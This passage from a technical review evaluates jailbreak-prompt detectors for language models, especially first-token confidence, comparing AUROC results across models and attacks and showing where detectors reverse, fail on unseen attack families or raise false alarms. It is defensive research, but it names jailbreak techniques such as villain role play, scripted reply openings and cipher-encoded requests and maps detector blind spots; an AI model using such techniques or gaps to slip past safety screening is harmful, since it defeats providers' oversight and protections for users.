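They compared their detector with three others: perplexity, SmoothLLM and GradSafe. SmoothLLM makes ten slightly altered copies of a prompt and compares the replies. GradSafe pairs the prompt with a compliant reply and examines the gradients, which show how training on that pair would change the model.

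The new detector added the least running time. Llama 2 took 394 seconds to answer a set of benign prompts without any detector, 396 with the full method, 405 with GradSafe, 412 with perplexity and 1,568 with SmoothLLM. The full method took far less time than SmoothLLM, but only about 4% less than perplexity.

### Results for first-token confidence alone

The table gives the AUROC of first-token confidence without the affirmative instruction. Low confidence counts as suspicious, so a value below 0.5 means the jailbreaks tended to have higher confidence than the benign prompts.

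| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Guanaco 7B | Guanaco 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| MAC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| AutoDAN | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| AdvPrompter | – | – | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| PAIR | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Hand-written, competing objectives | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
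| Hand-written, mismatched generalization | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Cipher | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

AdvPrompter rarely succeeded against Llama 2, so Chen and colleagues left those results out as unreliable. They did not run PAIR on Guanaco.

The score detects jailbreak prompts well on Llama 2, where all 14 AUROCs are above 0.75 and ten are above 0.9, including both AUROCs for PAIR's fluent prompts. On the other four models, only two of 30 AUROCs are above 0.9, and 12 are below 0.5.

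The reversals are often strong. On Vicuna 13B with AutoDAN, at the one threshold for which the paper gives error rates, the detector flagged 95% of benign prompts and 3% of jailbreaks. Flagging the prompts above that threshold instead would have caught 97% of the jailbreaks and flagged 5% of the benign prompts. First-token confidence therefore separates AutoDAN's jailbreaks from benign prompts very well on this model, but the jailbreaks usually have higher confidence, the opposite of what the rule requires.

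The reversal seen with AutoDAN also occurs with two other automated attacks, GCG on Vicuna 7B and MAC on Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B and Guanaco 13B.

These figures were measured at a temperature chosen with the help of known jailbreaks. The paper reports only six results for MSP at the ordinary temperature of 1, covering AutoDAN and Cipher on the three 7B models, and they range from 0.16 to 0.92.

### The same templates on different models

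The automated attacks can write different prompts for each model, so a reversal between models could come from the prompts. The hand-written templates are a cleaner test because their wording is fixed. Here are four of them:

| Template | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Guanaco 7B | Guanaco 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role play with a villain | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
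| Scripted opening for the reply | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Request in a letter-substitution code | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Several techniques combined | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Low first-token confidence identifies the villain role play almost perfectly on Llama 2 7B, but on Vicuna 7B high confidence identifies it nearly as well. Detection can also depend on model size. For the combined template, AUROC is 0.99 on the smaller Llama 2 and 0.49, no better than guessing, on the larger one.

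Averages over templates hide much of this. On Vicuna 7B, the AUROCs for the 13 templates that rely on competing objectives range from 0.03 to 0.75, and six are below 0.5. Their average is 0.43, which by itself would suggest that the score carries little information. Across all 28 templates, 19 have AUROCs below 0.5 on Guanaco 7B, and none do on Llama 2 7B.

### Can a different rule fix the reversals?

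A provider could respond to these results by keeping the rule that low confidence is suspicious, deciding separately for each model whether low or high confidence is suspicious, or flagging both unusually low and unusually high confidence.

Keeping the rule is reasonable only on Llama 2. If a detector is tested on equal numbers of prompts from each attack, with the same benign prompts for every attack, its AUROC on the mix is the average of its AUROCs on the separate attacks. The middle column here averages the columns of the main results table. The last column does the same for the full method, which adds the affirmative instruction.

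| Model | First-token confidence alone | Full method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Even on Llama 2, low confidence is not specific to jailbreaks. Gabriel and Wang used low confidence at the start of an answer to find factual errors, so the rule may also flag harmless questions that a model can't answer reliably.

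Choosing whether to flag high or low confidence for each model helps less than the strong reversals suggest. On Vicuna 7B, flagging high confidence instead of low would raise the AUROC from 0.03 to 0.97 for GCG and from 0.17 to 0.83 for AutoDAN, but lower it from 0.80 to 0.20 for Cipher and from 0.85 to 0.15 for AdvPrompter. The average over the eight rows would rise only from 0.46 to 0.54. A provider that made this choice using only GCG and AutoDAN would see excellent results on those two attacks but then miss most AdvPrompter jailbreaks.

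A two-sided rule, which flags prompts with either very low or very high confidence, can catch more attacks but also raises more false alarms. On Vicuna 13B, the paper's threshold for AdvPrompter catches 82% of AdvPrompter's jailbreaks and flags 17% of benign prompts. Adding the reversed AutoDAN threshold would catch 97% of AutoDAN's jailbreaks and flag another 5% of benign prompts, for a total of about 22%. The provider would need labelled examples of both kinds of attack to set the two thresholds. The rule would still miss any jailbreak whose confidence falls in the middle of the benign range, which may be true of many GCG and PAIR jailbreaks, since those attacks have AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.53 on this model.

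### What the affirmative instruction adds

The full method, Free Jailbreak Detection, combines the fitted temperature with the affirmative instruction ("You are a good Assistant" or similar).

With the instruction, the AUROC is above 0.7 for all 44 combinations of model and attack in the main results, so jailbreak prompts tend to get lower confidence than other prompts in every combination. The full method beats first-token confidence alone in 41 of the 44. The largest exception is AdvPrompter on Vicuna 13B, where the full method lowers the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.72.

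Chen and colleagues also tested the temperature and the instruction separately on the three 7B models:

| Attack and model | Neither | Temperature only | Instruction only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoDAN, Llama 2 7B | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| AutoDAN, Vicuna 7B | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| AutoDAN, Guanaco 7B | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Cipher, Llama 2 7B | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
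| Cipher, Vicuna 7B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Cipher, Guanaco 7B | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The instruction alone raises the AUROC by an average of 0.25, compared with 0.05 for the temperature alone. The full method's success is therefore weak evidence that plain MSP can detect jailbreak prompts, especially on Vicuna 7B with AutoDAN, where nearly all of the improvement comes from changing the prompt.

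The instruction has a loose precedent in ODIN's pixel changes, which also tend to raise confidence more on inputs the detector should let through. But ODIN calculates a separate change for each image, while the instruction is the same for every prompt. There was also no theoretical reason to expect a compliment to the assistant to work.

The choice of instruction can affect detection. The paper reports results for four others on Llama 2 7B, and all four improve the detection of AutoDAN. For Cipher, the conclusion depends on which of the paper's tables supplies the score without any instruction. Three of the four instructions fall short of the AUROC of 0.964 in one table, but all four exceed the 0.934 in another. Because these two scores for the same set-up differ by 0.03, small differences elsewhere in the paper shouldn't be given much weight.

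The instruction also changes the replies users see, because the model answers the prompt with the extra sentence added. Replies with and without it had an average semantic similarity of 0.74, where identical replies would normally score 1. Results on two tests of answer quality were mixed: the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.4% to 19.6%, while the score on Arena-Hard-Auto fell from 0.5 to 0.4. The instruction doesn't seem to harm replies much, but a provider would have to test it like any other change to a system prompt.

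### A learned instruction

Chen and colleagues then replaced the sentence with an instruction learned from examples. This instruction consists of the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent tokens, rather than readable text. Training adjusts these numbers without changing the model. It pushes the probability of the most likely first token towards 1 for benign prompts, while for jailbreaks it pushes the model towards giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

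The training jailbreaks came from GCG and AutoDAN. Each cell gives the AUROC with the ordinary instruction, then with the learned one:

| Jailbreaks | Used in training | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Guanaco 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | Yes | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.725 / 0.989 | 0.952 / 0.990 |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 0.958 / 0.970 | 0.796 / 0.997 | 0.895 / 0.982 |
| Cipher | No | 0.990 / 0.994 | 0.863 / 0.931 | 0.830 / 0.883 |
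| Hand-written | No | 0.960 / 0.984 | 0.799 / 0.858 | 0.860 / 0.908 |

These are the best results in the paper, and the improvement on Cipher and the hand-written templates shows that the instruction helps somewhat with attacks not used to train it. The improvement was much larger on the training attacks. On Vicuna 7B, the AUROC rose by an average of 0.23 on the two kinds of jailbreak used in training and by 0.06 on the two others.

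The learned instruction also changes what low confidence means, because training has taught the model to spread its probabilities on jailbreak prompts. Low confidence is now the output of a small trained classifier. The AUROC of 0.997 on AutoDAN shows that Vicuna 7B can distinguish these jailbreaks from benign prompts after training on labelled examples. It does not show that jailbreaks make the model uncertain without that training.

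### The limits that the paper states

Chen and colleagues say their method does slightly worse than perplexity on GCG's unreadable prompts. But the gap is large on Vicuna 7B, where the full method scores 0.73 and perplexity scores 0.99, and on Guanaco 13B the scores are 0.71 and 0.98. The learned instruction closes the gap on the three models they tried it on, but it needs labelled jailbreaks.

They also concede that an attacker who knows both the model and the detector can weaken the detector, and that the method does not work consistently well on all models because models respond to prompts so differently. They suggest adding information from inside the model.

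### Evidence from newer models

Chen and colleagues also tested two text models beyond the original six, Llama 3 8B (released in 2024) and GPT-3.5, using jailbreaks made for Vicuna, Llama 2 or Guanaco that also worked on the new target. The full method did well on both, with an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.94 on Llama 3 and between 0.94 and 0.96 on GPT-3.5, though it beat GradSafe by only 0.01 to 0.02 on Llama 3. The paper gives no results for first-token confidence alone on either model, so it is unknown whether that score would have reversed.

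On LLaVA-1.6, a model that accepts images and is built on Mistral 7B, first-token confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.85 on one set of image-based jailbreaks and between 0.58 and 0.66 on three others. All four scores are above 0.5, the level expected by chance, but only the first shows useful detection.

There seems to be no direct replication of the plain score on newer chat models. The closest substitute is the score in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, 2026), which covers the first ten tokens of the reply. The model picks its most likely token at each step, so that token's probability is the MSP for that step. The score is a weighted average of the negative logarithms of these ten probabilities, with more weight on tokens whose removal would change the meaning more. A higher score means lower confidence. A score of 0.15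 corresponds to a typical top probability of about 0.86, and a score of 0.44 to about 0.64.

They ran 50 benign prompts, 50 plainly harmful requests and 50 jailbreaks on each of eight models. The jailbreaks included prompts with stray words inserted and prompts that asked for a persona. The table gives the average score for the middle half of each group:

| Model | Benign | Plainly harmful | Jailbreak | Jailbreaks answered |
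| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 96% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% |

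Confidence was lower on jailbreaks than on benign prompts for six of the eight models, including the newer Llamas. Vicuna 13B was again an exception, with slightly higher confidence on jailbreaks. Confidence was also higher on jailbreaks for Falcon3, which refused all of them. Models can refuse with near certainty. Llama 2's score of 0.01 on plainly harmful requests corresponds to a typical top probability of 0.99. A rule that flags low confidence would therefore treat refused requests and failed jailbreaks as safe, which does little harm as long as the model keeps refusing.

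This gives some support to the general idea that confidence falls when a jailbreak succeeds, but confidence over ten tokens can behave differently from first-token confidence. When Chen and colleagues averaged confidence over up to ten tokens, detection improved for some attacks and models but worsened for AutoDAN on all three models they tested. The tests by Rubenbauer and colleagues were also small, and they set a lenient threshold, with a quarter of the benign prompts scoring above it.

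Other recent work does not test the plain score. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the early token probabilities of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 2. They compared it with 13 other detectors, but the two they call confidence-based rely on the model's own assessment, not on first-token confidence. *What Intermediate Layers Know* leaves a comparison with detectors based on output probabilities to future work. It instead measures the trend in uncertainty as a model reads a prompt, which for harmful prompts was downward in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 but upward in Gemma.

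### Which explanation fits the pattern?

Unfamiliarity explains these results poorly. If strange text lowered confidence, GCG's unreadable prompts should lower it on every model, but their AUROC is 0.03 on Vicuna 7B. Requests in a letter-substitution code are equally unfamiliar to all six models, yet their AUROC ranges from 0.28 to 0.98. Llama 2 and Vicuna had similar pretraining, so differences in familiarity with the text are unlikely to explain such large reversals. PAIR's prompts also don't fit the explanation, because they are fluent and predictable but still lower confidence on Llama 2.

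The conflict explanation fits these results better. It predicts a drop in confidence on models with a strong tendency to refuse, and Llama 2 is the only one of the three families on which every attack lowers confidence. It can also explain the results for the scripted opening. Llama 2 may divide its probability between the script and a refusal, while Vicuna, which had less training to refuse, may follow the script with high confidence. Rubenbauer and colleagues similarly argue from their own results that their signal is a by-product of safety training.

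But confidence also drops on models with less safety training or little tendency to refuse. GCG and the scripted opening both lower it on Guanaco 7B almost as reliably as on Llama 2, though Guanaco had no comparable safety training. In the tests by Rubenbauer and colleagues, Mistral answered 62% of plainly harmful requests and the distilled DeepSeek model answered 94%, so neither had much tendency to refuse. Jailbreaks still lowered confidence sharply on both. At least half of DeepSeek's jailbreak scores were 0.81 to two decimal places, however, so the attack text may simply have triggered the same stock opening each time.

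A third possibility is that the difference comes partly from the benign prompts. An AUROC compares two groups, so a low value for Vicuna doesn't have to mean that jailbreaks make it unusually confident. Vicuna may begin ordinary answers in many different ways, which would give the benign prompts low confidence. Llama 2's openings may be so uniform that almost any unusual prompt lowers its confidence, whether or not the model is close to refusing. Llama 2 7B's confidence was above 0.9999 on both of the real prompts used earlier to illustrate temperature. That is surprisingly high for the first word of an open-ended answer, perhaps because the first token is sometimes a formatting token, such as a space. If so, part of the signal on Llama 2 is unrelated to the choice between "Sure" and "I cannot".

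The conflict explanation is the best one Chen and colleagues offer, but it is probably incomplete. To test it, researchers would need to publish the most likely first tokens and their probabilities for both jailbreaks and benign prompts, and record which jailbreaks succeeded.

### Does one rule work everywhere?

Premise 4, that one direction and one threshold work across models and kinds of attack, is false for first-token confidence alone. The direction changes between Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, even for templates with the same wording. It also changes between attacks on a single model, which fitting the direction to each model can't solve. On Vicuna 13B, the AUROC is 0.05 for AutoDAN and 0.90 for AdvPrompter.

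A weaker version of the premise holds for Llama 2, where low confidence is a sign of a jailbreak for every attack tested. With the affirmative instruction, this relationship holds on all six models, but the AUROCs don't show that one threshold would work for all of them. For each new model, a provider would have to refit the temperature, check whether each kind of jailbreak lowers or raises confidence, and reset the threshold. Even then, the next kind of jailbreak might not lower the model's confidence.

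## What richer readings of the model add

First-token confidence reduces tens of thousands of probabilities to one number, so very different distributions can get the same score. Suppose a model gives "Sure" and "I" a probability of 0.5 each on one prompt, and on another gives one token 0.5 and fifty others 0.01 each. The MSP is 0.5 for both, but the first distribution fits a conflict between complying and refusing, while the second fits broad uncertainty about how to begin. Entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread, is 1 bit for the first and 3.8 bits for the second.

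The model's hidden state, an internal list of numbers, determines the logits, which determine the probabilities and therefore their maximum. Each step can lose information about the prompt but cannot add any, so the best possible detector based on the hidden state is at least as good as the best one based on the maximum. It is also harder to find, because a rule for one number needs only a threshold and a choice of which side to flag, while a rule for thousands of numbers usually has to be learned from labelled examples. When a richer detector does better, the gain may come from the extra information or from the labels.

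### The fifty largest probabilities

Single Pass Detection, the method of Candogan and colleagues, keeps much more of the output than its maximum:

1. It records the 50 largest probabilities at each of the first five positions of the reply.
2. It takes the negative logarithm of each, which gives 250 numbers per prompt.
3. A support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary between two groups of labelled examples, classifies the prompt as a jailbreak or benign.

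The 250 numbers record how large the probabilities are but not which tokens they belong to. The SVM can distinguish probability split between two tokens from probability spread over many, but it can't directly distinguish a split between "Sure" and "I" from one between "Sure" and "Here".

The table shows the share of prompts flagged. PAP rewrites harmful requests as persuasive prose. AlpacaEval (general instructions) and QNLI (factual questions) are benign.

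| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 99.75% | 99% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 96% |
| PAIR | – | 79% |
| PAP | – | 84% |
| AlpacaEval (benign) | 0.25% | 12.5% |
| QNLI (benign) | 0% | 11.7% |

Every jailbreak in these tests had succeeded against a model, so the results don't cover failed attempts.

The Vicuna 13B column is more informative because first-token confidence did so badly on that model. In Chen and colleagues' tests, its AUROC there was 0.52 for GCG and 0.05 for AutoDAN. Those tests used different prompts, but the contrast is large enough to suggest two separate gains. For AutoDAN, the maximum probability already separated the groups well, but in reverse, so the SVM may have needed labels mainly to learn the direction. For GCG, the maximum probability contained almost no usable information, so the rest of the output must have supplied it.

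A false positive rate of 12% is still far too high for most services. The service in the opening example, with its million prompts, would flag about 120,000 harmless ones.

The method also works when a commercial interface returns only the five most likely tokens, though less well. Using 25 positions instead of five, it caught 87% of jailbreaks on GPT-3.5, 85% on GPT-4 and 91% on GPT-4o-mini, with false positive rates between 9.5% and 13.3%. The GPT-4 figure is based on only 40 jailbreaks.

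In a side experiment, Candogan and colleagues asked Vicuna to begin its answers to benign prompts with "Sure, here is", and the false positive rate fell from 11.8% to 0.5%. This supports the suggestion that Vicuna is difficult because it starts ordinary answers in many different ways, which makes them harder to distinguish from jailbreaks. A provider would have to add the request to every prompt, but the experiment added it only to benign ones, so it has not yet been shown to work as a remedy.

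Candogan and colleagues also trained the SVM on hidden states from the model's last layer, before the model converts them to probabilities. On Vicuna, false positives fell from about 12% to 0.25% on AlpacaEval and to zero on QNLI, while detection of PAIR rose from 79% to 91%. Detection of PAP fell from 84% to 64%, but only 25 test prompts used that attack. Both versions learned from labelled jailbreaks, so the comparison is good evidence that the 250 output numbers leave out useful information.

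### Attacks the detector has not seen

Single Pass Detection learns from labelled jailbreaks, so it is not OOD detection, and its results on familiar attacks say little about new ones. Candogan and colleagues tested this on Vicuna by training the SVM on some attacks and testing it on others. Adaptive is an attack from the same family as GCG. Each cell gives the share of jailbreaks caught:

| Tested on | Trained on GCG | Trained on AutoDAN | Trained on PAIR | Trained on GCG and PAIR |
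| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 98% | 0% | 34% | 99% |
| Adaptive | 71% | 0% | 46% | 92% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 98.5% | 13% | 2% |
| PAIR | 5% | 0% | 83% | 71% |
| PAP | 36% | 3% | 84% | 68% |

If these versions flagged about 12% of benign prompts, as the full detector did, the one trained on GCG was less likely to flag an AutoDAN jailbreak than a benign prompt.

Detection transfers fairly well within a family, such as from GCG to Adaptive, or from PAIR to PAP, two attacks that use a language model to write the prompts. Candogan and colleagues conclude that the training data needs examples from an attack's family but not of the attack itself. They don't consider this a major disadvantage, since retraining the SVM takes a few seconds. But somebody has to discover a new family and collect examples first, and until then the detector may catch almost none of its prompts.

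The detector can also flag benign prompts of a kind missing from its training data. On Vicuna, it flagged 67.6% of prompts from a collection of coding tasks, and adding 200 of these prompts to the training data cut the rate to 8.6%. On Llama 2, the rate was only 0.2% even without any coding examples, so it depends on the model as well as the detector.

### More tokens without more labels

SENTRY, a detector by Rubenbauer and colleagues, sets its threshold using only benign prompts, at the score that a quarter of them exceed. The model first generates ten tokens. If these include a refusal phrase, SENTRY assumes that any attack has failed and does not flag the prompt. Otherwise, it flags the prompt if the weighted score described earlier is above the threshold.

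Although the paper calls this score predictive entropy, it adds positions and weights to MSP without using any more of each distribution.

To see what the weights contribute, compare SENTRY with the unweighted average over the same ten tokens. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are successful jailbreaks, and recall is the share of successful jailbreaks flagged:

| Model | SENTRY, precision / recall | Unweighted, precision / recall |
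| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.76 / 0.94 | 0.76 / 0.94 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 / 1.00 | 0.53 / 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 / 0.98 | 0.54 / 0.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.55 / 0.28 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.70 / 0.33 | 0.75 / 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 0.82 / 0.68 | 0 / 0 |

On the Llama chat models, the plain average finds nearly all the successful jailbreaks, and the weights mostly reduce false alarms. On Vicuna, the weights worsen the results. The Vicuna and Mistral rows are less reliable because successful jailbreaks were identified by keyword search, and these models have no standard refusal phrase to search for.

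SENTRY also had much higher recall than Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model trained to moderate text, on every model in the table except Vicuna. That comparison is hard to interpret because Llama Guard received only ten tokens of each reply, and the paper notes that Llama Guard needs considerably more text to work.

The threshold is a bigger concern. On 50 benign prompts, a quarter of Llama 3's scores were above 0.21. Rubenbauer and colleagues also scored 2,000 prompts from another collection and counted those the model didn't refuse as benign. A quarter of the prompts counted as benign scored above 0.34. The middle half of their scores averaged 0.24, so the original threshold would probably have flagged more than half of those prompts. Some may have been harmful, but a threshold set on 50 examples needs checking against real traffic.

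### Which words are likely

ProbGuard, by Huang and colleagues, keeps the words that MSP and Single Pass Detection discard. It also has a different goal, which is to estimate the chance that the reply will turn out to be unsafe. To train it, they did the following:

1. A chat model wrote the first few tokens of a reply. At each position, they kept the 50 most likely tokens and their probabilities.
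2. They converted each of these tokens into the numerical form that a second language model uses for text, and averaged them in proportion to their probabilities.
3. They let the chat model finish the reply 16 times from the same point. A trained judge labelled each version safe or unsafe, and the share labelled unsafe became the target.
4. They trained the second model to predict this share from the prompt and the averages.

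If half the probability is on "Sure" and half on "I", the averages contain information about both words, whichever one the chat model picks.

Huang and colleagues included two confidence baselines. Verbalized Confidence has the model state an estimate in words, and P(True) uses the probability the model assigns to a statement being true. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, here the average squared difference between the predicted and target risk, for which zero is perfect. The results cover nine combinations of model and dataset:

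| Method | Best and worst Brier score | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbalized Confidence | 0.04–0.37 | 0.18 |
| P(True) | 0.21–0.38 | 0.28 |
| ProbGuard, 8 billion parameters | 0.004–0.07 | 0.03 |

Always predicting a risk of 0.5 gives a Brier score of at most 0.25, so P(True) did worse than that in at least seven of the nine combinations. Verbalized Confidence did better, and its average beat Llama Guard 3's (0.31). But the paper doesn't test either baseline on jailbreaks, and their failure is evidence against asking a model to judge its own risk, not against MSP.

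In the jailbreak test, six attacks succeeded against Qwen3 8B in 54% of attempts on one set of requests and 38% on another. Stopping replies that ProbGuard rated unsafe after ten tokens cut both rates below 1%. Llama Guard 3, the best of the other detectors on average, reduced them to 3.7% and 1.2%. The results don't include a false positive rate, so it is unclear how many harmless replies each detector would have stopped.

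ProbGuard's success is weaker evidence for the value of output probabilities than it first appears, because ProbGuard also reads the prompt and is itself a large language model. On one dataset, a version that received only the tokens the chat model chose had Brier scores of 0.016, 0.029 and 0.006 on the three chat models, compared with 0.014, 0.023 and 0.004 with the probabilities. The unchosen tokens helped, but most of the accuracy was available without them.

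### Uncertainty while the model reads the prompt

All these methods wait for the model to begin its reply. *What Intermediate Layers Know* instead measures uncertainty over the prompt's own tokens, partway through the model's computation:

1. The model processes the prompt once. The method takes the hidden state at every token from eight of the model's layers.
2. It multiplies each hidden state by the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final hidden state into logits. This technique, called the logit lens, shows roughly what the model would predict as the next token if it stopped at that layer.
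3. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the method computes their entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Each layer now has a series of entropies, one for each position in the prompt.
4. It summarises each series in a single number, such as its average or a measure of whether it tends to rise or fall.

Monotonicity and Kendall's τ are two ways to measure the trend in a sequence of entropies, such as 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2. Monotonicity is the share of steps that go in the expected direction. If that direction is downward, the monotonicity here is 0.75, because three of the four steps go down. Kendall's τ compares every pair of positions, not just neighbours. Nine of the ten pairs go down and one goes up, so τ is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8.

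This table gives the AUROC for telling AdvBench's harmful requests from ordinary chatbot prompts, using a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model:

| Summary of the entropies | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Monotonicity | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

Kendall's τ is the most consistent of the three here, although its AUROC on Qwen3 fell to 0.54 with another set of harmful requests. The direction of the trend also has to be fitted to each model, so premise 4 has the same problem as it did with first-token confidence.

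The paper's appendix partly contradicts its claims that averages are weak and that the signal fades at the last layer. Averaged over six pairs of datasets, average entropy at the last layer had an AUROC of 0.91 on Llama and 0.92 on Qwen3, better than Kendall's τ at the layer featured in the main results (0.80 and 0.75). On Gemma, its AUROC was only 0.64. The appendix figures never fall below 0.5, perhaps because they use whichever direction of the score worked better, so they may be somewhat too high. Even so, the output of two of the three models seems to contain the signal.

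These experiments tested plainly worded harmful requests, not jailbreaks. The Llama and Gemma versions were base models, which lack the safety training that would create a conflict between answering and refusing, so the conflict explanation can't account for their results. The method may be detecting differences in subject or wording, and it did worse than chance when the benign prompts resembled harmful ones.

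### Probes on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 10,800 jailbreak attempts that combined 300 harmful requests with 35 attack methods. The probes used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, averaged across layers, to predict whether an attempt would succeed. This task differs from separating jailbreaks from benign prompts and is arguably harder, since successful and failed attempts both contain harmful requests.

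With equal numbers of successful and failed jailbreak attempts, the probes were more than 80% accurate on two Llama models and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% accurate on Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted attack was typically below 70%, and often below the 50% expected from guessing, except on Ministral, where the probes transferred consistently better.

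When the researchers shifted the models' hidden states in the direction a probe associated with failed attacks, the models refused more often. The probes had therefore detected something that affects compliance, not just each attack's style, although it differed between attacks.

The SVM in one study used output probabilities and the probes in another used hidden states, but both performed poorly on unfamiliar attack families. Reading more of the model is therefore unlikely to be enough to detect new attacks.

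### Learning from harmful requests instead of jailbreaks

One way around the problem is to train a detector without jailbreaks and hope that it recognises the harmful request inside them. *Alert* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained its detector only on benign prompts and plainly worded harmful ones, then tested it on three kinds of jailbreak, mixed with roughly equal numbers of benign prompts. Average accuracy was 96% on Llama 3 8B, 90% on Vicuna 7B and 94% on Mistral 7B, compared with 76%, 51% and 56% for Free Jailbreak Detection.

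Alert's performance depends heavily on which of the model's internal numbers it uses. A layer in these models computes two lists of numbers and multiplies them, so one list can suppress entries in the other. Alert reads both lists in the fourth layer before the multiplication. It also gives less weight to tokens whose values are far from those in ordinary prompts, which reduces the influence of the text wrapped around the request. On AutoDAN jailbreaks against Llama 3, accuracy was 49% with the layer's ordinary hidden state, 94% with the two lists, and 98% with both the two lists and the token weights.

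However, Lin and colleagues used AutoDAN jailbreaks to choose the layer, so the design relied partly on attack examples. This is less worrying because the results were equally good on the other two attacks. Accuracy also fell to 68% on Vicuna for AutoDAN jailbreaks in XSTest, a benchmark whose safe prompts are written to resemble unsafe ones.

*Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes* (Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) describes another detector, one closer to the original idea of measuring uncertainty. The researchers grouped sampled replies into clusters, computed an entropy score that takes safety into account, and trained probes to predict this score from hidden states before the model writes anything. Semantic entropy measures variation in meaning, so replies that begin with "Sure" and "Here" don't count as disagreeing if they give the same recipe.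 On Llama 3.2 3B, with 9,697 harmful and 7,000 benign prompts, the AUROC was 0.989. Yigit and colleagues report that the detector needs a hundredth of the computation of defences that sample several replies. The result suggests that hidden states can predict a better measure of uncertainty than the first token's probability, although it comes from a single small model.

### What developers use

Screening can take little extra compute when it reuses the model's own computations, as Anthropic's newer system does. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) calculates that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the model itself takes roughly 54 billion. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also describes efficiency as central to proposals for using probes against misuse.

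First-token confidence was attractive mainly because it takes little compute, and probes take nearly as little for anyone with access to the model's internals. Probes can also be accurate at very low false positive rates. With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of real user conversations, the probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* were about as robust to jailbreaks as separate classifier models. Probes that used fewer layers did worse.

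These probes target only harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, rather than jailbreaks in general, and they assess the exchange as it unfolds. A fluent jailbreak that looks harmless at first can trigger them once the reply becomes dangerous, whereas first-token confidence can flag it only before the reply begins.

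## Whether the detector sees jailbreaks or differences between datasets

Most of the experiments so far compare jailbreaks from one source with benign prompts from another. The two groups therefore differ in many ways besides whether the prompts are jailbreaks, and any of these differences could change a model's confidence. The AUROC measures how well a score separates the groups, whatever the reason.

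### What differs besides the jailbreak

Chen and colleagues built most of their jailbreaks from AdvBench's requests, which are mostly one-sentence commands. They matched these with benign prompts from three collections. Pure-Dove contains conversations between people and GPT-4, Open-Platypus is meant to improve logical reasoning, and SuperGLUE tests language understanding. The groups differ in at least four ways:

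| Difference | Jailbreaks | Benign prompts | Possible effect on first-token confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic | Crime, weapons, fraud | Everyday and academic subjects | Sensitive topics may make a warning or refusal more likely |
| Task | Write or explain something | Conversation, reasoning, short answers | Some tasks have one obvious first word, others have many |
| Length | Attack text often adds a paragraph or more | Varies by collection | Longer prompts can steer the opening more strongly |
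| Template | Many prompts share the same text | Mostly written separately | One template can give hundreds of prompts the same opening |

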